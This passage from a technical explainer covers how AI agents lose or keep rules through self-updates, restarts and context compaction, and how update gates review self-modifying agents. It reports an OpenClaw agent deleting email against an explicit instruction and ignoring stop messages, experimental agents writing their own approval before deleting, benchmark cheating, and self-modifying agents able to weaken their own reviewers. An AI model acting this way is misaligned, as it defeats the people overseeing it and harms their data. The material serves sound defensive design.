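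Such a test requires someone to decide what should stay true through an update. Hayden, Magill and colleagues review earlier attempts at a general definition of a correct update in *Specifying and Verifying the Correctness of Dynamic Software Updates*. One definition required the updated program to behave exactly like the old one, but this rules out bug fixes and new features.

*A formal framework for on-line software version change* (Gupta, Jalote and Barua, 1996) introduced a more flexible definition, called reachability. It accepts an update if the program eventually reaches a state that the new version could have reached by itself. Hayden and colleagues object that this is too strict in some cases and too lenient in others. In their example, the new version of a file server limits the connections from each computer. If one computer is already over the limit and never disconnects, keeping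 its connections violates the definition. Dropping every connection satisfies it, although people update a server while it is running to avoid dropping connections.

Hayden and colleagues instead have programmers write down what a client of the program should be able to rely on. Some properties should hold in both versions, such as that a stored value is still there after the update. Others apply only to new features, or allow for a change in how clients make requests. For the invoice agent, one property would be that if a bill rises above the approved amount, the agent doesn't pay it until someone approves the new amount. This has to hold no matter when the update happens.

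To check these properties, they combined the old program, the new program and the conversion code into one program that simulates an update at every permitted point. Existing verification tools then searched it and found mistakes in conversion code, some that the researchers had planted and others that they had made by accident. Checking an update took about four times as long as checking a single version. The method covers single-threaded C programs. It could in principle check the code that compares a payment with `up_to`, but not what a language model will decide to do.

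Gupta and colleagues showed that the validity of an online change is undecidable in general, which means that no algorithm can correctly judge every update to every program. Baresi and colleagues give a short proof. Suppose a component calls a function *g* twice to compute *g*(*g*(2)), and the system is correct if the result is 0. The old *g* always returns 0. The new *g* returns 1 for the input 2 and 0 for the input 1. For any other input, it runs some program *h* and then returns 0.

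- With only the old version, *g*(2) is 0 and *g*(0) is 0, so the result is correct.
- With only the new version, *g*(2) is 1 and *g*(1) is 0, so the result is also correct.
- If the update comes between the two calls, the old *g*(2) returns 0, and the new *g*(0) then runs *h*. The result is correct only if *h* finishes.

An algorithm that could judge this update for any *h* could therefore tell whether any program finishes. That is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Waiting until the function is idle doesn't help, because it is already idle when this update happens.

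Programmers can still prove that a particular update is correct, and Gupta and colleagues gave conditions that guarantee an update is valid for one type of programming language. But an automatic checker that never accepts a faulty update must reject or fail to decide on some good ones. An agent that writes its own updates can make them easier to check by keeping changes to stored data small.

### Replaying an old log with new code

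Durable workflow systems such as Temporal face a version of the same problem. Temporal recovers a task by replay, running its code again with the logged results. This works only if the code requests the same steps in the same order as before.

Suppose version 1 reads a bill and then asks the manager for approval. Version 2 checks for duplicate bills before asking. When version 2 replays the log of the $1,800 payment, its second step is the duplicate check, but the second entry in the log is the approval request. Temporal can't match them, so it reports a non-determinism error and the task stops.

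Temporal demonstrates this failure with a research agent. An operator can reset the task to a point before the change, but loses the results of model calls the company has already paid for. With an invoice agent, a reset could also discard the record of a payment.

One remedy is patching, in which the programmer adds a branch to the code so that tasks started before the change skip the duplicate check and newer tasks run it. Each branch has to stay until the last old task finishes. If tasks run for months, branches accumulate, and an agent that later edits the code might delete one that looks unnecessary.

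The alternative is pinning. According to Temporal's *Worker Versioning*, a pinned task is guaranteed to finish on the version it is assigned to, while an "auto-upgrade" task moves to new versions and still needs patching. Pinning provides much the same guarantee as version consistency without any state conversion. But the company has to keep version 1 running until its last task ends, and Temporal's *Roll out and pin Workflows* warns that long tasks can prevent an old version from being retired.

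A task pinned to an old version keeps that version's rules as well as its obligations. If the approval threshold is written into the code and the company lowers it from $500 to $300, payments pinned to version 1 still use $500. The threshold should therefore be in a separate policy record that both versions read. Pinned tasks also remain exposed to any security flaw in version 1.

Temporal's *Upgrade on Continue-as-New* describes how a pinned task that runs for months or years can change version without patching. The task can periodically end its current run and continue as a fresh one with a new log, and it can change version at that point. Version 2 then has no old log to replay, but it must be able to read the state that the previous run passed on. For the invoice agent, that state includes the approval and its limit.

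### State that the supervisor holds during the switch

Some state, such as an open network connection, is difficult to write to a file. When a process ends, the operating system closes its connections unless another process also holds them. systemd, the program that starts and supervises services on most Linux machines, can hold them in its file descriptor store. A file descriptor is a number that a process uses to refer to an open file or connection. Before version 1 exits, it sends systemd a named copy of each descriptor, and systemd passes the copies to version 2 when it starts.

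This works well for the socket on which the agent listens for new connections. If the manager's approval arrives while neither version is running, Linux can queue the connection until version 2 accepts it. The queue has limited space, and the sender may give up if version 2 takes too long.

A connection already in use is harder to hand over. systemd keeps it open, but doesn't record which messages version 1 had sent or was waiting to receive. If the connection is encrypted, as a bank's would be, version 2 also needs the encryption keys from version 1's memory. It is usually simpler to open a new connection and repeat the request with the same idempotency key. By default, systemd keeps the stored descriptors during a restart but releases them when an operator stops the service.

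An update to Linux itself would normally erase systemd's memory too. In recent versions of Linux, Kexec Handover lets the old kernel (the core of the operating system) mark areas of memory that the new kernel must leave intact. The Live Update Orchestrator uses this to let a program preserve selected files held in memory and retrieve them after the switch. Its main purpose is to update cloud servers without shutting down the virtual machines that run on them. The new kernel must still be able to read the format of whatever the old one preserved, just as version 2 must be able to read the format of an approval.

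### Moving a running agent in Wactorz

Wactorz, the system for agents in homes and factories, transfers an agent's state when it moves the agent to another machine. The main machine coordinates every move, and Kasnesis and colleagues describe the steps:

1. The main machine stops the agent first, so that anything the agent saves as it shuts down goes with it.
2. It sends the agent's state to the destination. Large items travel separately in pieces, and the destination checks each one against a digital fingerprint.
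3. The destination starts the agent and confirms that it has started. Until then, the source keeps its own copy.
4. If no confirmation comes, the main machine tells the destination to drop the agent and restarts it where it was.

In the demonstration, the people-counting agent moved from a laptop to a small Raspberry Pi computer and continued from the same count. The main machine always supplies the agent's program from its own copy, so a compromised machine can't send back altered code.

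Stopping the agent before moving it normally ensures that only one copy runs. But if the network fails just after the destination starts the agent, both the confirmation and the order to drop the new copy can get lost. The main machine then restarts the original, leaving two copies running. For an agent that makes payments, each move should therefore also issue a new fencing token.

Some state, such as an open camera connection or network socket, can't move. It blocks the move unless the operator forces it, and then Wactorz leaves those items behind and lists them. By default, Wactorz limits ordinary state to 8 MiB and large items to 64 MiB. The main machine rejects returning data that could run code when loaded, such as some saved machine-learning models, so an agent that has to return needs to store its model in a safer format. Both machines must run the same release series of Wactorz.

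A supervisor could use the same handover to replace version 1 of an agent with version 2 on one machine, but it would need a stricter check. Wactorz waits only for the agent to start, and the invoice agent with unlimited approval would start normally. Before discarding version 1's copy, the supervisor could have version 2 list its open obligations, with the amount and approval limit for each, and compare them with version 1's records. If an $1,800 payment had lost its $1,800 approval limit, the mismatch would then show up before the agent paid anyone.

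## How standing instructions and checks survive a loss of context

Comparing the two versions' records can reveal a lost approval limit only if the limit was in one of them. Many standing instructions exist only as a sentence someone typed into the conversation. An agent can lose such an instruction without a crash or an update, because the harness shortens the conversation as it grows, and the model can't follow a local rule that is no longer in its input. A supervisor that checks only for crashes and hangs can't detect this loss.

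### Compaction step by step

Harnesses measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words (and unrelated to fencing tokens). Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, write the condition for compacting a conversation *H* as

ℓ(*H*) ≥ *αL*,

where ℓ(*H*) is the conversation's length in tokens, *L* is the most the model can take, and *α* is a fraction that the harness's developer chooses. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put *α* at 90% to 95% for most harnesses. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and *α* at 0.9, the invoice agent's harness would compact at 180,000 tokens, which a full mailbox can reach quickly. Compaction then takes four steps:

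1. The harness sends the conversation to a model, usually the one that does the agent's work, and asks for a summary.
2. It removes the old messages from the agent's input.
3. It builds a new input from the system prompt (fixed instructions that the harness includes in every call), the summary and, in some harnesses, the latest messages.
4. The agent continues its task. At the next compaction, the harness summarises the first summary along with everything that came after it.

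When Wang and colleagues compacted conversations of 100,000 tokens, the summaries averaged 1/182 of the original length, or roughly 550 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token conversations were nearly as long, so a summary of a longer conversation has less room for each part of it.

A summary's contents depend partly on the prompt used to produce it. Anthropic's default prompt covers anything that would help to continue the task, such as its current state and the next steps. The Pi prompt, which OpenClaw uses, also has a heading for the user's constraints and preferences. A summary of the invoice agent's week might accurately record that the agent has requested a $240 payment and has to pay a supplier $1,800 on Friday. But if it omits the rule that the manager must approve payments above $500, the agent may pay the supplier on Friday without waiting for approval.

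The harness's log may still contain the rule, but if nothing in the model's input refers to the rule, nothing prompts the model to check the log. A context reset also removes any summary, unless the harness saves it and loads it into the new conversation.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported that an OpenClaw agent had lost an instruction this way. The agent ran on a Mac mini and was already archiving old mail from other accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Yue asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". The same procedure had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

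The agent started deleting instead. Willison (2026), a software developer who reposted Yue's account, describes a screenshot in which the agent runs one terminal command after another. One command includes the comment "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what the agent was doing, and at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 told it to stop. The messages had no effect, so Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there.

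Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that when Yue questioned the agent afterwards, it said it had violated the instruction and had saved that instruction to memory as a hard rule. OpenClaw keeps that memory in a file, which compaction doesn't change.

Yue said the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which dropped the instruction. Only Yue's account supports this, because the screenshot shows the commands and the stop messages but not the compaction summary, which would show whether the instruction was dropped. Yue had also searched the agent's instruction files beforehand and deleted every line found that told it to be proactive, but later wrote that a missed line might have played a part.

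It is also unclear how much was deleted. Windows Central reports hundreds of deleted emails, while Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reports that the entire inbox was deleted. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cites a single news story and describes only an attempt to delete emails.

Wang and colleagues tested whether compaction could produce this behaviour. They gave an agent based on the model gpt-oss-120b a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The delete tool required no separate approval. They compacted the conversation at 100,000 tokens with the Pi prompt, making 20 summaries. They then continued the conversation five times from each summary, using phrases such as "Keep going."

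The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email in 30 of 100 sessions. It did so in 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary had kept the instruction (8%) and in 28 of the 75 where it hadn't (37%). These percentages are rough because they come from only 20 separate summaries. They make Yue's explanation plausible, but they can't show what happened in Yue's inbox.

Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the delete tool and eventually deleted eight emails. A rule in the model's input therefore makes violations less likely but doesn't prevent all of them.

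### Local rules and general safety norms

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) measured how compaction affects different kinds of rule. In each of nine tasks, an agent receives a rule, works through a series of harmless requests, and then receives a request that would break the rule. A program grades the agent's final tool call, for instance by reading the amount of a purchase, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. Seven models did every task three times under each of seven conditions, giving 1,323 episodes.

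With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, the violation rate was 30%. Agents that had never received the rule broke it in 47% of episodes, so one compaction raised the violation rate almost two-thirds of the way to the rate without the rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5 to zero for GLM-5.1, with Gemini-3.5-flash at 4%.

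The difference came from whether the summary kept the rule, which Chen had another model judge for five of the models. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 episodes where the summary kept it and in 38% of the 315 where the summary dropped it.

Long conversations can also make a model overlook a rule, so Chen ran a separate test on GLM-5.1. The model broke no rules in an uncompacted conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and 0% of the time when the rule was restored to the same summary.

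Compaction did far more harm to local rules than to general safety norms:

| Rule | Type | Rise in violations after compaction, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Write emails only in English | Local | 67 |
| Don't email anyone outside the company | Local | 62 |
| Don't buy anything above $100 | Local | 43 |
| Don't send status reports by email | Local | 43 |
| Deploy only to the approved region | Local | 33 |
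| Don't delete production data | General | 14 |
| Don't read a secret access key | General | 10 |
| Don't disclose a customer's social security number | General | 0 |
| Don't turn off security logging | General | 0 |

The averages are 50 points for local rules and 6 for general ones. Chen argues that they differ because training has already taught the models to refuse violations of general rules, and compaction doesn't undo training. An agent that is losing its employer's rules can therefore pass a test that covers only general rules.

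The model that writes the summary can affect rule violations more than the model that acts on it. Chen had three models write summaries and passed each summary to all three. With summaries by GLM-5.1, violation rates stayed between 7% and 13% whichever model acted. With summaries by DeepSeek-V4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, they ranged from 33% to 93%. A self-update that only switches to a cheaper summarising model could therefore make the invoice agent break rules it used to follow.

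Chen's main experiment allowed very little space for each summary, so the 30% figure is probably high for a harness with more generous limits. In a separate test, 88% of rules survived in summaries of up to 300 words, but only 23% survived in summaries of 15 words. But most of the main experiment involved only one compaction, and the violation rate reached 78% after four.

### Which rules survive in longer conversations

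Wang and colleagues' test suite, CONPACT, uses conversations nearer the length at which harnesses usually compact. It tests whether summaries keep what the team calls side constraints, which are users' instructions about how to do a task that also apply to later work. The team wrote 15 of these and inserted them, one at a time, into existing conversations of about 100,000 tokens. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of them.

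The results behind that average vary widely. The table shows how often the constraint survived when it was in the first user message. The GPT-5.4-mini conversations were fewer and longer, at 220,000 tokens.

| Summarising model and prompt | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, Anthropic prompt | 2% | 1% | 3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 19% | 8% | 1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36% | 20% | 0% |
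| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 54% | 26% | 28% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88% | 98% | 7% |

No combination was reliable in every setting. The Pi prompt's heading for constraints helped a lot in the first two settings but not at all in chat, where conversations had hundreds of turns and the subject kept changing.

Several other things affected survival:

- **Length.** In tool-use conversations of 10,000 tokens, the better summarisers kept about 90% of constraints. The share fell steadily as conversations grew.
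- **Position.** With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, 36% of constraints survived from the start of a tool-use conversation, 57% from the middle and 80% from the end. A rule that someone states on the first day is therefore in the worst place.
- **Wording.** Calling the instruction "an important constraint" raised survival from 9% to 22% for gpt-oss-120b with the Anthropic prompt. Adding that it applied for the rest of the session raised it only slightly further.
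- **Type.** Summaries kept preferences, such as using metric units, more often than instructions about how to work.

Avoiding compaction isn't a complete remedy either. Wang and colleagues tested gpt-oss-120b on six constraints whose effects are easy to observe, letting it respond freely and call tools. It complied in 73% of clear cases when the constraint was somewhere in the full conversation, 32% after compaction, and 28% when it had never received the constraint. When they added the constraint after the summary, compliance was 99.7%. A larger context window can postpone compaction, but a short input with the rule near the end works better than a long one with the rule near the beginning.

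### Why benchmark scores hide the loss

Salle and colleagues found that ordinary performance tests can entirely miss an agent's loss of instructions. They ran coding agents on three benchmarks with tasks that take hours, such as reproducing a research paper's results, and triggered compaction at points ranging from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. Scores barely changed for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose windows hold about a million tokens. Only GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, clearly did worse on one benchmark when its harness compacted earlier.

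The agents' summaries lost rules over time. In ProgramBench, one of the benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. The agent may not copy the original, use the internet, or base its version on the original code. On average, the first summary left out about one of these three rules and the tenth left out about two, although the agents were told each time to include constraints that should persist. Once a summary omits a rule, the agent has no source from which to restore it in the next one.

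On average, GPT-5.3-Codex's summaries left out 2.73 of the three rules, GPT-5.4's left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6's left out 0.51. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real sessions in which people worked with a coding agent. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, then checked the next summary for each one. It had dropped 19% overall, but the rate depended on the kind of constraint:

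| Kind of constraint | Dropped from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
| How to work | 35.9% |
| What not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The summaries therefore lost instructions about process and limits about six times as often as descriptions of the product. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue the task, which it can do without knowing the limits. An agent can also recover much of what it was building from its own files, whereas an instruction about how to work may exist only in the lost context. Similarly, the invoice agent can find unpaid bills again in the mailbox, but not the $500 rule. If the company measured only how many bills the agent paid on time, losing the rule might even improve the score.

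Constraints survived far more often in these sessions than in CONPACT. One likely reason is that users' constraints related to the work at hand, while Wang and colleagues had inserted theirs into unrelated conversations. The models probably matter too, because when Wang and colleagues tested 126 constraints from real software projects, no summariser kept more than 28.6% of them. Salle and colleagues didn't measure how often the agents in these sessions broke a dropped instruction.

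### Keeping the rule in the model's input

Asking for the rule in the summary helps only somewhat. Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the Anthropic prompt asking the model to keep every lasting user instruction in the summary. In chat conversations, the instructions' survival rate rose from 1% to 25% for gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% for Qwen3-30B. Three other methods don't rely on the summary.

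Pinning keeps the exact text of a rule in a separate buffer and adds it to the model's input after every compaction. Chen tested it on all seven models, and none of them broke a rule. The pinned text took about 47 tokens. Pinning didn't make the agents too cautious. They completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the ordinary conversation.

Pinning protects only rules that someone has identified and can state in a sentence or two. The model also has to interpret any later text that appears to change them. Violations rose from zero to 17% when the model received a message presented as an operator's update replacing the pinned rules. Pinned text can't settle who may release the agent from a promise, because the model receives the rule and the supposed update through the same channel. The manager needs a way to change the $500 limit outside the conversation.

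Wang and colleagues propose using extraction to automate the choice of what to preserve. A small model checks each user message for lasting instructions and adds any it finds to a list, which the harness places after the summary. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints in CONPACT, and agents complied with 93% to 96% of them.

That still leaves up to one rule in ten missing. The extractor did worst on constraints about actions, such as asking before sending a message, capturing 88% of them. It also reads only users' messages, so it would miss a payment limit in a policy document that the agent opened with a tool. Because the extractor only adds to the list, if a manager raised the limit from $500 to $1,000, the agent would have two conflicting rules.

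The third method is to keep rules in a file and reload it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads an instruction file called CLAUDE.md at the start of each session and again after compaction. According to Anthropic's documentation, instructions fare differently depending on where the user puts them:

| Where the instruction is | After compaction in Claude Code |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Unchanged |
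| CLAUDE.md in the project's main folder | Reloaded from disk |
| CLAUDE.md in a subfolder | Absent until the agent opens a file in that subfolder |
| Rule that applies only to certain files | Absent until the agent opens a matching file |
| Conversation only | Survives only if the summary keeps it |

With this method, a correct rule in the wrong place may not load when the agent needs it. Claude Code's notes to itself have a similar limit. At the start of a session, it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main notes file, so a rule on line 201 is on disk but not in the model's input. A self-update can cause the same loss if the new version looks for its instructions in a different file.

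Anthropic describes the file's contents as context and doesn't guarantee that the model will comply with them, even when the file loads correctly. Pinning and extraction have the same limitation.

### Enforcing the rule outside the model

Anthropic recommends using a hook to block an action regardless of what the model decides. A hook is a small program that the harness runs at a fixed point, such as just before a tool call. Compaction can't remove a hook because the hook isn't part of the conversation.

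The invoice agent's company can put such a check in its payment gateway, which every payment has to pass through. The check needs only a few lines:

```
if request.amount > 500:
    if not approval_covers(request.invoice, request.amount):
        hold(request)
```

Suppose the harness compacts the conversation on Thursday, and the summary mentions the $1,800 payment but not the approval rule. When the model calls the payment tool on Friday, the gateway searches for the manager's approval of $1,800 for invoice 5521, finds none, and holds the request. It would do the same after a crash, a context reset or an update to version 2, because the check uses the amount and the approval record, not the conversation.

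| Where the $500 rule is | After compaction | After a restart or self-update | If the model ignores the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | Often lost | Lost unless the harness reloads it | The agent pays |
| Pinned text | Kept | Kept if it is in durable storage and the new process loads it | The agent pays |
| Extracted list | Kept if the extractor recognised the rule | Kept on the same conditions as pinned text | The agent pays |
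| Instruction file | Reloaded | Reloaded if the new process reads the same file | The agent pays |
| Check in the gateway | Unaffected | Unaffected if the agent can't edit the gateway | The gateway holds the payment |

The manager has to send the approval directly to the gateway. If the agent could write the approval record, it could approve its own payment, much as the agent in the inbox experiment produced its own permission to delete.

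The check must also cover every way the agent can take the action. Yue's agent deleted mail through terminal commands, so a hook on a dedicated "delete email" tool wouldn't have stopped it. An account that could read mail but not delete it would have prevented the deletions, because the mail service enforces that limit on every command.

A check enforces only the condition written into it. The code above examines one request at a time, so it would allow four payments of $450, although they add up to the $1,800 that needed approval. An agent without the rule in its input might split the bill simply to spread out the cost, with no intent to evade the check. The gateway should therefore add up all payments for the same invoice before comparing the total with the limit.

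Some rules are harder to turn into code than others. Chen's grading program recognised violations from the tool calls alone, so a gateway could run the same tests before each call and block emails to outside addresses or purchases above $100. An instruction to cite primary sources, which is one of CONPACT's constraints, has no such simple test. For rules like that, text in the model's input may be the only practical option.

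The $500 rule should be in both the pinned text and the payment gateway's check. When the gateway holds a payment, its error message can include the rule, which puts it back into the model's input. But if the rule is only in the check, an agent that has lost it won't see it again until Friday, when the supplier is due to be paid and the manager may be away. If the rule were also in the pinned text, the agent would see it earlier and ask the manager on Wednesday.

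## Reviewing a new version before it runs, and going back if it fails

A payment gateway checks only the payments an agent requests, so a supplier can still go unpaid if a faulty new version never requests the payment. The company therefore also needs an update gate, a procedure outside the agent that decides whether a proposed version may run.

Suppose version 1 of the invoice agent once paid a bill twice because the supplier had emailed it twice. The agent proposes a version 2 that ignores any bill matching an earlier one in supplier and amount. This fixes the fault, but if a firm sends two separate bills for $240, version 2 pays only the first. A full update gate has seven stages, several of which could catch the mistake:

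| Stage | What happens | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The agent submits the changed code and a reason | "Stop paying bills twice" |
| Frozen snapshot | The gate copies the code and uses that copy from then on | The agent can't alter the rule after a reviewer has read it |
| Tests | The gate runs the copy on prepared cases | Version 2 ignores a repeated bill and still asks for approval of $1,800 |
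| Review | People or other models look for harm that the tests don't cover | A reviewer asks about two separate bills for $240 |
| Trial | The supervisor runs the new version with limited powers and keeps the old one ready | Version 2 lists the payments it would make, while version 1 makes the real ones |
| Promotion | The supervisor makes the new version the default for later starts | Version 2 takes over |
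| Rollback | If the new version fails, the supervisor restores the old one | Version 1 returns, and the firm gets its second $240 |

### Releases that need confirmation

Erlang's release handler treats every new release as provisional. In an example from Erlang/OTP, a system is running version A when an operator installs version B. Version B takes over at once, but if the system reboots, it starts version A again. Version B becomes the default only after a separate command, `make_permanent`. Erlang/OTP's *release_handler* lists four states that a release can be in:

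| State | Meaning | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Unpacked | The files are on disk, but the release isn't running | An operator installs or removes it |
| Current | The release is running but unconfirmed | An operator makes it permanent, replaces it or removes it |
| Permanent | The system starts this release after a reboot | It becomes old when another release becomes permanent |
| Old | An earlier release that is still on disk | An operator installs it again, reboots into it or removes it |

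Only one Erlang release can be permanent at a time, and the release handler will not remove it. A reboot therefore restores the old version unless someone has confirmed the new one. This matters because a version that fails to start can't request a rollback. Erlang requires a separate program called `heart` to monitor the system's heartbeat and trigger the reboot.

The release handler can also check a release before installing it. It examines the upgrade instructions, looks for missing applications and makes sure the new code loads. None of these checks would find the fault with the $240 bills.

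The timing of the confirmation determines how much protection the rule gives. If version B confirmed itself as soon as it started, the rule would protect only against a failure to start. The invoice agent's supervisor could instead wait until version B had listed its obligations correctly and handled a day's bills.

Any reboot during the trial brings back version A, even one caused by a power cut, so a longer trial makes an accidental rollback more likely. A reboot doesn't run the instructions for downgrading, so files that version B has rewritten stay in version B's format, and version A may misread them. During the trial, version B should therefore write only records that version A can also read.

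### How Ouroboros reviews its own changes

The coding agent Ouroboros has a more thorough review before a new version runs. Its launcher handles startup, process supervision and the emergency stop, and is separate from the repository the agent can edit. That repository contains the agent's task loop, tools, prompts and memory code. It also contains the review logic, so the agent can propose changes to the code that reviews its proposals.

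The owner limits what the agent can edit by choosing one of three modes. "Light" blocks all edits to the repository, and "advanced" allows ordinary edits but protects the files that govern the agent. "Pro" allows edits to protected files if they pass review, so the current reviewers can approve weaker rules for later reviewers.

As *Ouroboros* describes it, a proposed change goes through these steps:

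1. Fixed checks examine the version number, data boundaries and code size.
2. The gate computes a fingerprint of the change, a short code that differs if any part of the change differs.
3. A panel of several models reviews the change. If too few of them respond, the result can't count as a pass.
4. The gate computes the fingerprint again. If it no longer matches, the change doesn't go in.

The second fingerprint prevents the agent from getting approval for a harmless draft and then altering it. Any new edit also cancels the earlier review. Because updates need a minimum number of reviewers, an outage delays them rather than letting them through unreviewed.

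The panel judges each change against a "constitution", a document of principles and operating limits. The harness rereads this document from disk on every pass through the task loop and never shortens it, so compaction can't remove it. Ordinary editing tools can't change it either.

The panel normally reads only the change, and a change can look harmless while breaking code elsewhere. In one setting, another reviewer therefore reads the whole repository. The owner can turn this extra review off to save space in the model's input.

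The agent can also switch to another model, which may refuse fewer requests or cost far more, even though the visible interface stays the same. Ouroboros therefore treats the choice of model as a configuration change that it has to audit. A spending cap outside the agent, which the agent can't raise with its ordinary tools, limits the cost of any bad update that passes review.

A rollback doesn't need a new review if it restores a version that has already passed one. This avoids leaving a faulty version running while a panel deliberates. However, the restored version may lack a later security fix, and its old review won't have covered that.

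### The Hope deployment

The longest publicly documented run of Ouroboros is an agent called Hope, which has been talking with people and changing its own code since February 2026. People can report faults and suggest changes, but Hope chooses which changes to pursue. *Ouroboros* gives these figures up to 6 August 2026:

| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Running time | 161 days |
| People who took part | About 3,600 |
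| Public messages handled | 222,474 |
| Spending on models | $110,600 |
| Self-modification commits (changes accepted into the code) | 1,085 |
| Share of commits written by the agent | 94.2% |
| Reviewed attempts at self-modification | 1,522 |
| Share of recent attempts that review blocked | 63.5% |

Hope therefore changed itself almost seven times a day. If every commit came from one of the reviewed attempts, at most 437 of the 1,522 attempts (29%) failed. The recent block rate is more than twice that, and the published figures don't explain the difference. The reviewers may have become stricter, Hope may have begun attempting harder changes, or the two counts may not cover the same changes.

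A block rate of 63.5% shows that the panel doesn't approve every change, but not how many of the blocked changes were harmful or how many harmful changes passed.

One of Hope's repairs shows what reviewers have to look for. After people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, Hope added a guard that blocks exact duplicates. Like the invoice agent's rule about repeated bills, this guard could also block legitimate repeats.

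In the other case, Hope's detailed self-reviews were failing because they gave the model too much text. Hope rewrote the code to select a limited set of files, favouring those most connected to other code. Such a rule could leave out a small file with few connections, and a company's approval check may be in such a file.

Hope is a single lineage, with each version descending from the one before. It shows that an agent can change itself more than a thousand times under this kind of gate and still be working after five months. Nobody ran a similar agent without a gate, so we don't know how much the gate contributed.

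The 1,085 commits also aren't independent tests. If the reviewing models share a blind spot with the agent, which *Ouroboros* acknowledges is possible, they can miss the same kind of fault every time. A second agent with the same starting code might have developed quite differently.

### Changes that fix one fault and cause another

Review catches the problem with the $240 bills only if a reviewer thinks of it. Another approach is to replay earlier work under the proposed change and measure what gets worse. Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues built a gate that does this for rules the agent writes (*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, 2026). After a failure, the agent writes itself a rule, such as checking a file's path before deleting anything. The rule is provisional until the gate has tested it.

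The gate replays up to three sessions in which the agent failed and up to two protected sessions, chosen from recorded sessions that scored well on at least one metric. It scores them from 0 to 1 on several metrics, such as task completion and correct use of tools. Let Δ(*i*, *j*) be the change in metric *j* in session *i* when the rule is in force, and let *t* be the metric that the rule is supposed to improve. The gate admits the rule if

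Δ(*i*, *t*) ≥ 0.05 for at least one failed session *i*, and

Δ(*i*, *j*) > −0.05 for every replayed session *i* and every metric *j*.

Suppose the invoice agent's rule about repeated bills raises task completion from 0.40 to 0.70 in the session with the duplicate email, but lowers it from 0.90 to 0.50 in a protected session with two separate bills. The gate rejects the rule because of the drop in the protected session, however large the gain in the first.

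Tayebati and colleagues tested the gate in 16 runs, using four models and three benchmarks. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate admitted 1,244. Replay decided 383 of the rejections, and in 211 of those (55%) the rule fixed the failure it was written for but damaged something that used to work.

Replay was also the basis for admitting 420 rules. So a third of the 631 rules that improved their target in replay did measurable damage elsewhere. A gate that tested only the original failure would have admitted all 631.

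That fraction could be too high or too low. Each test had at most two protected sessions, so the gate must have missed some damage. Agents also vary from run to run, so some of the recorded drops may have been due to chance.

When replay isn't possible, the gate uses a much weaker test. It checks the next three sessions and admits the rule if the original failure becomes less frequent, without checking for damage elsewhere. If there is no history to compare with, the gate sets the earlier failure rate to 100%, so a rule can pass even if the failure recurs in two of the three sessions. The gate rejected nothing on Terminal-Bench, where it couldn't replay sessions.

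Agents with the gate and its rules scored higher than unmodified agents in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. Tayebati and colleagues didn't test agents that adopt every rule immediately, so we can't tell how much the gate itself helped. The system cost 1.72 times as much to run as the unmodified agents and took roughly 1.7 to 7 times as long.

Rules that pass individually can still do harm together. In one run, the agent's advantage over the unmodified version fell from 0.017 in the first quarter of the tasks to −0.016 in the last, while its active rules grew from 13 to 70. The system retests the whole set of rules on stored cases, but it checks for a drop of at least 0.05 in a single case, and this decline was small and spread over many tasks. A company should therefore also compare the current agent with a much older version from time to time.

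The gate is designed for an agent that isn't trying to evade it. The agent has no tools for editing the evaluator, the gate, the stored sessions or the record of admitted rules, but Tayebati and colleagues don't defend against an agent that manipulates the evaluator or stores its changes elsewhere.

The metrics also measure only how reliably the agent does its tasks, not whether it has permission. Suppose the invoice agent proposes a rule that treats a day's silence from the manager as approval. The agent would complete more payments, so the rule could pass the gate. Tayebati and colleagues note that a developer could add permission or safety signals to the same test. For the invoice agent, one protected session should be a case in which it correctly waited for approval and left the bill unpaid.

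### Recording what an undo will need

If a change turns out badly, the simplest remedy is to restore the whole previous version. This is less attractive if the agent has made five good changes since, because they would be lost too. Undoing only the bad change requires information about the state before it.

*EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an update that raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60. Afterwards, the configuration contains only the 60, so the harness has to save the 30 before making the change.

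Writing "set the timeout to 30" into the undo program isn't a safe substitute, because the value may be 45 by the time the update runs. If the setting didn't exist before, the undo program has to delete it. Leaving aside resources such as network connections, the requirement is

*u*(*m*(*s*), *w*(*s*)) ≃ *s*,

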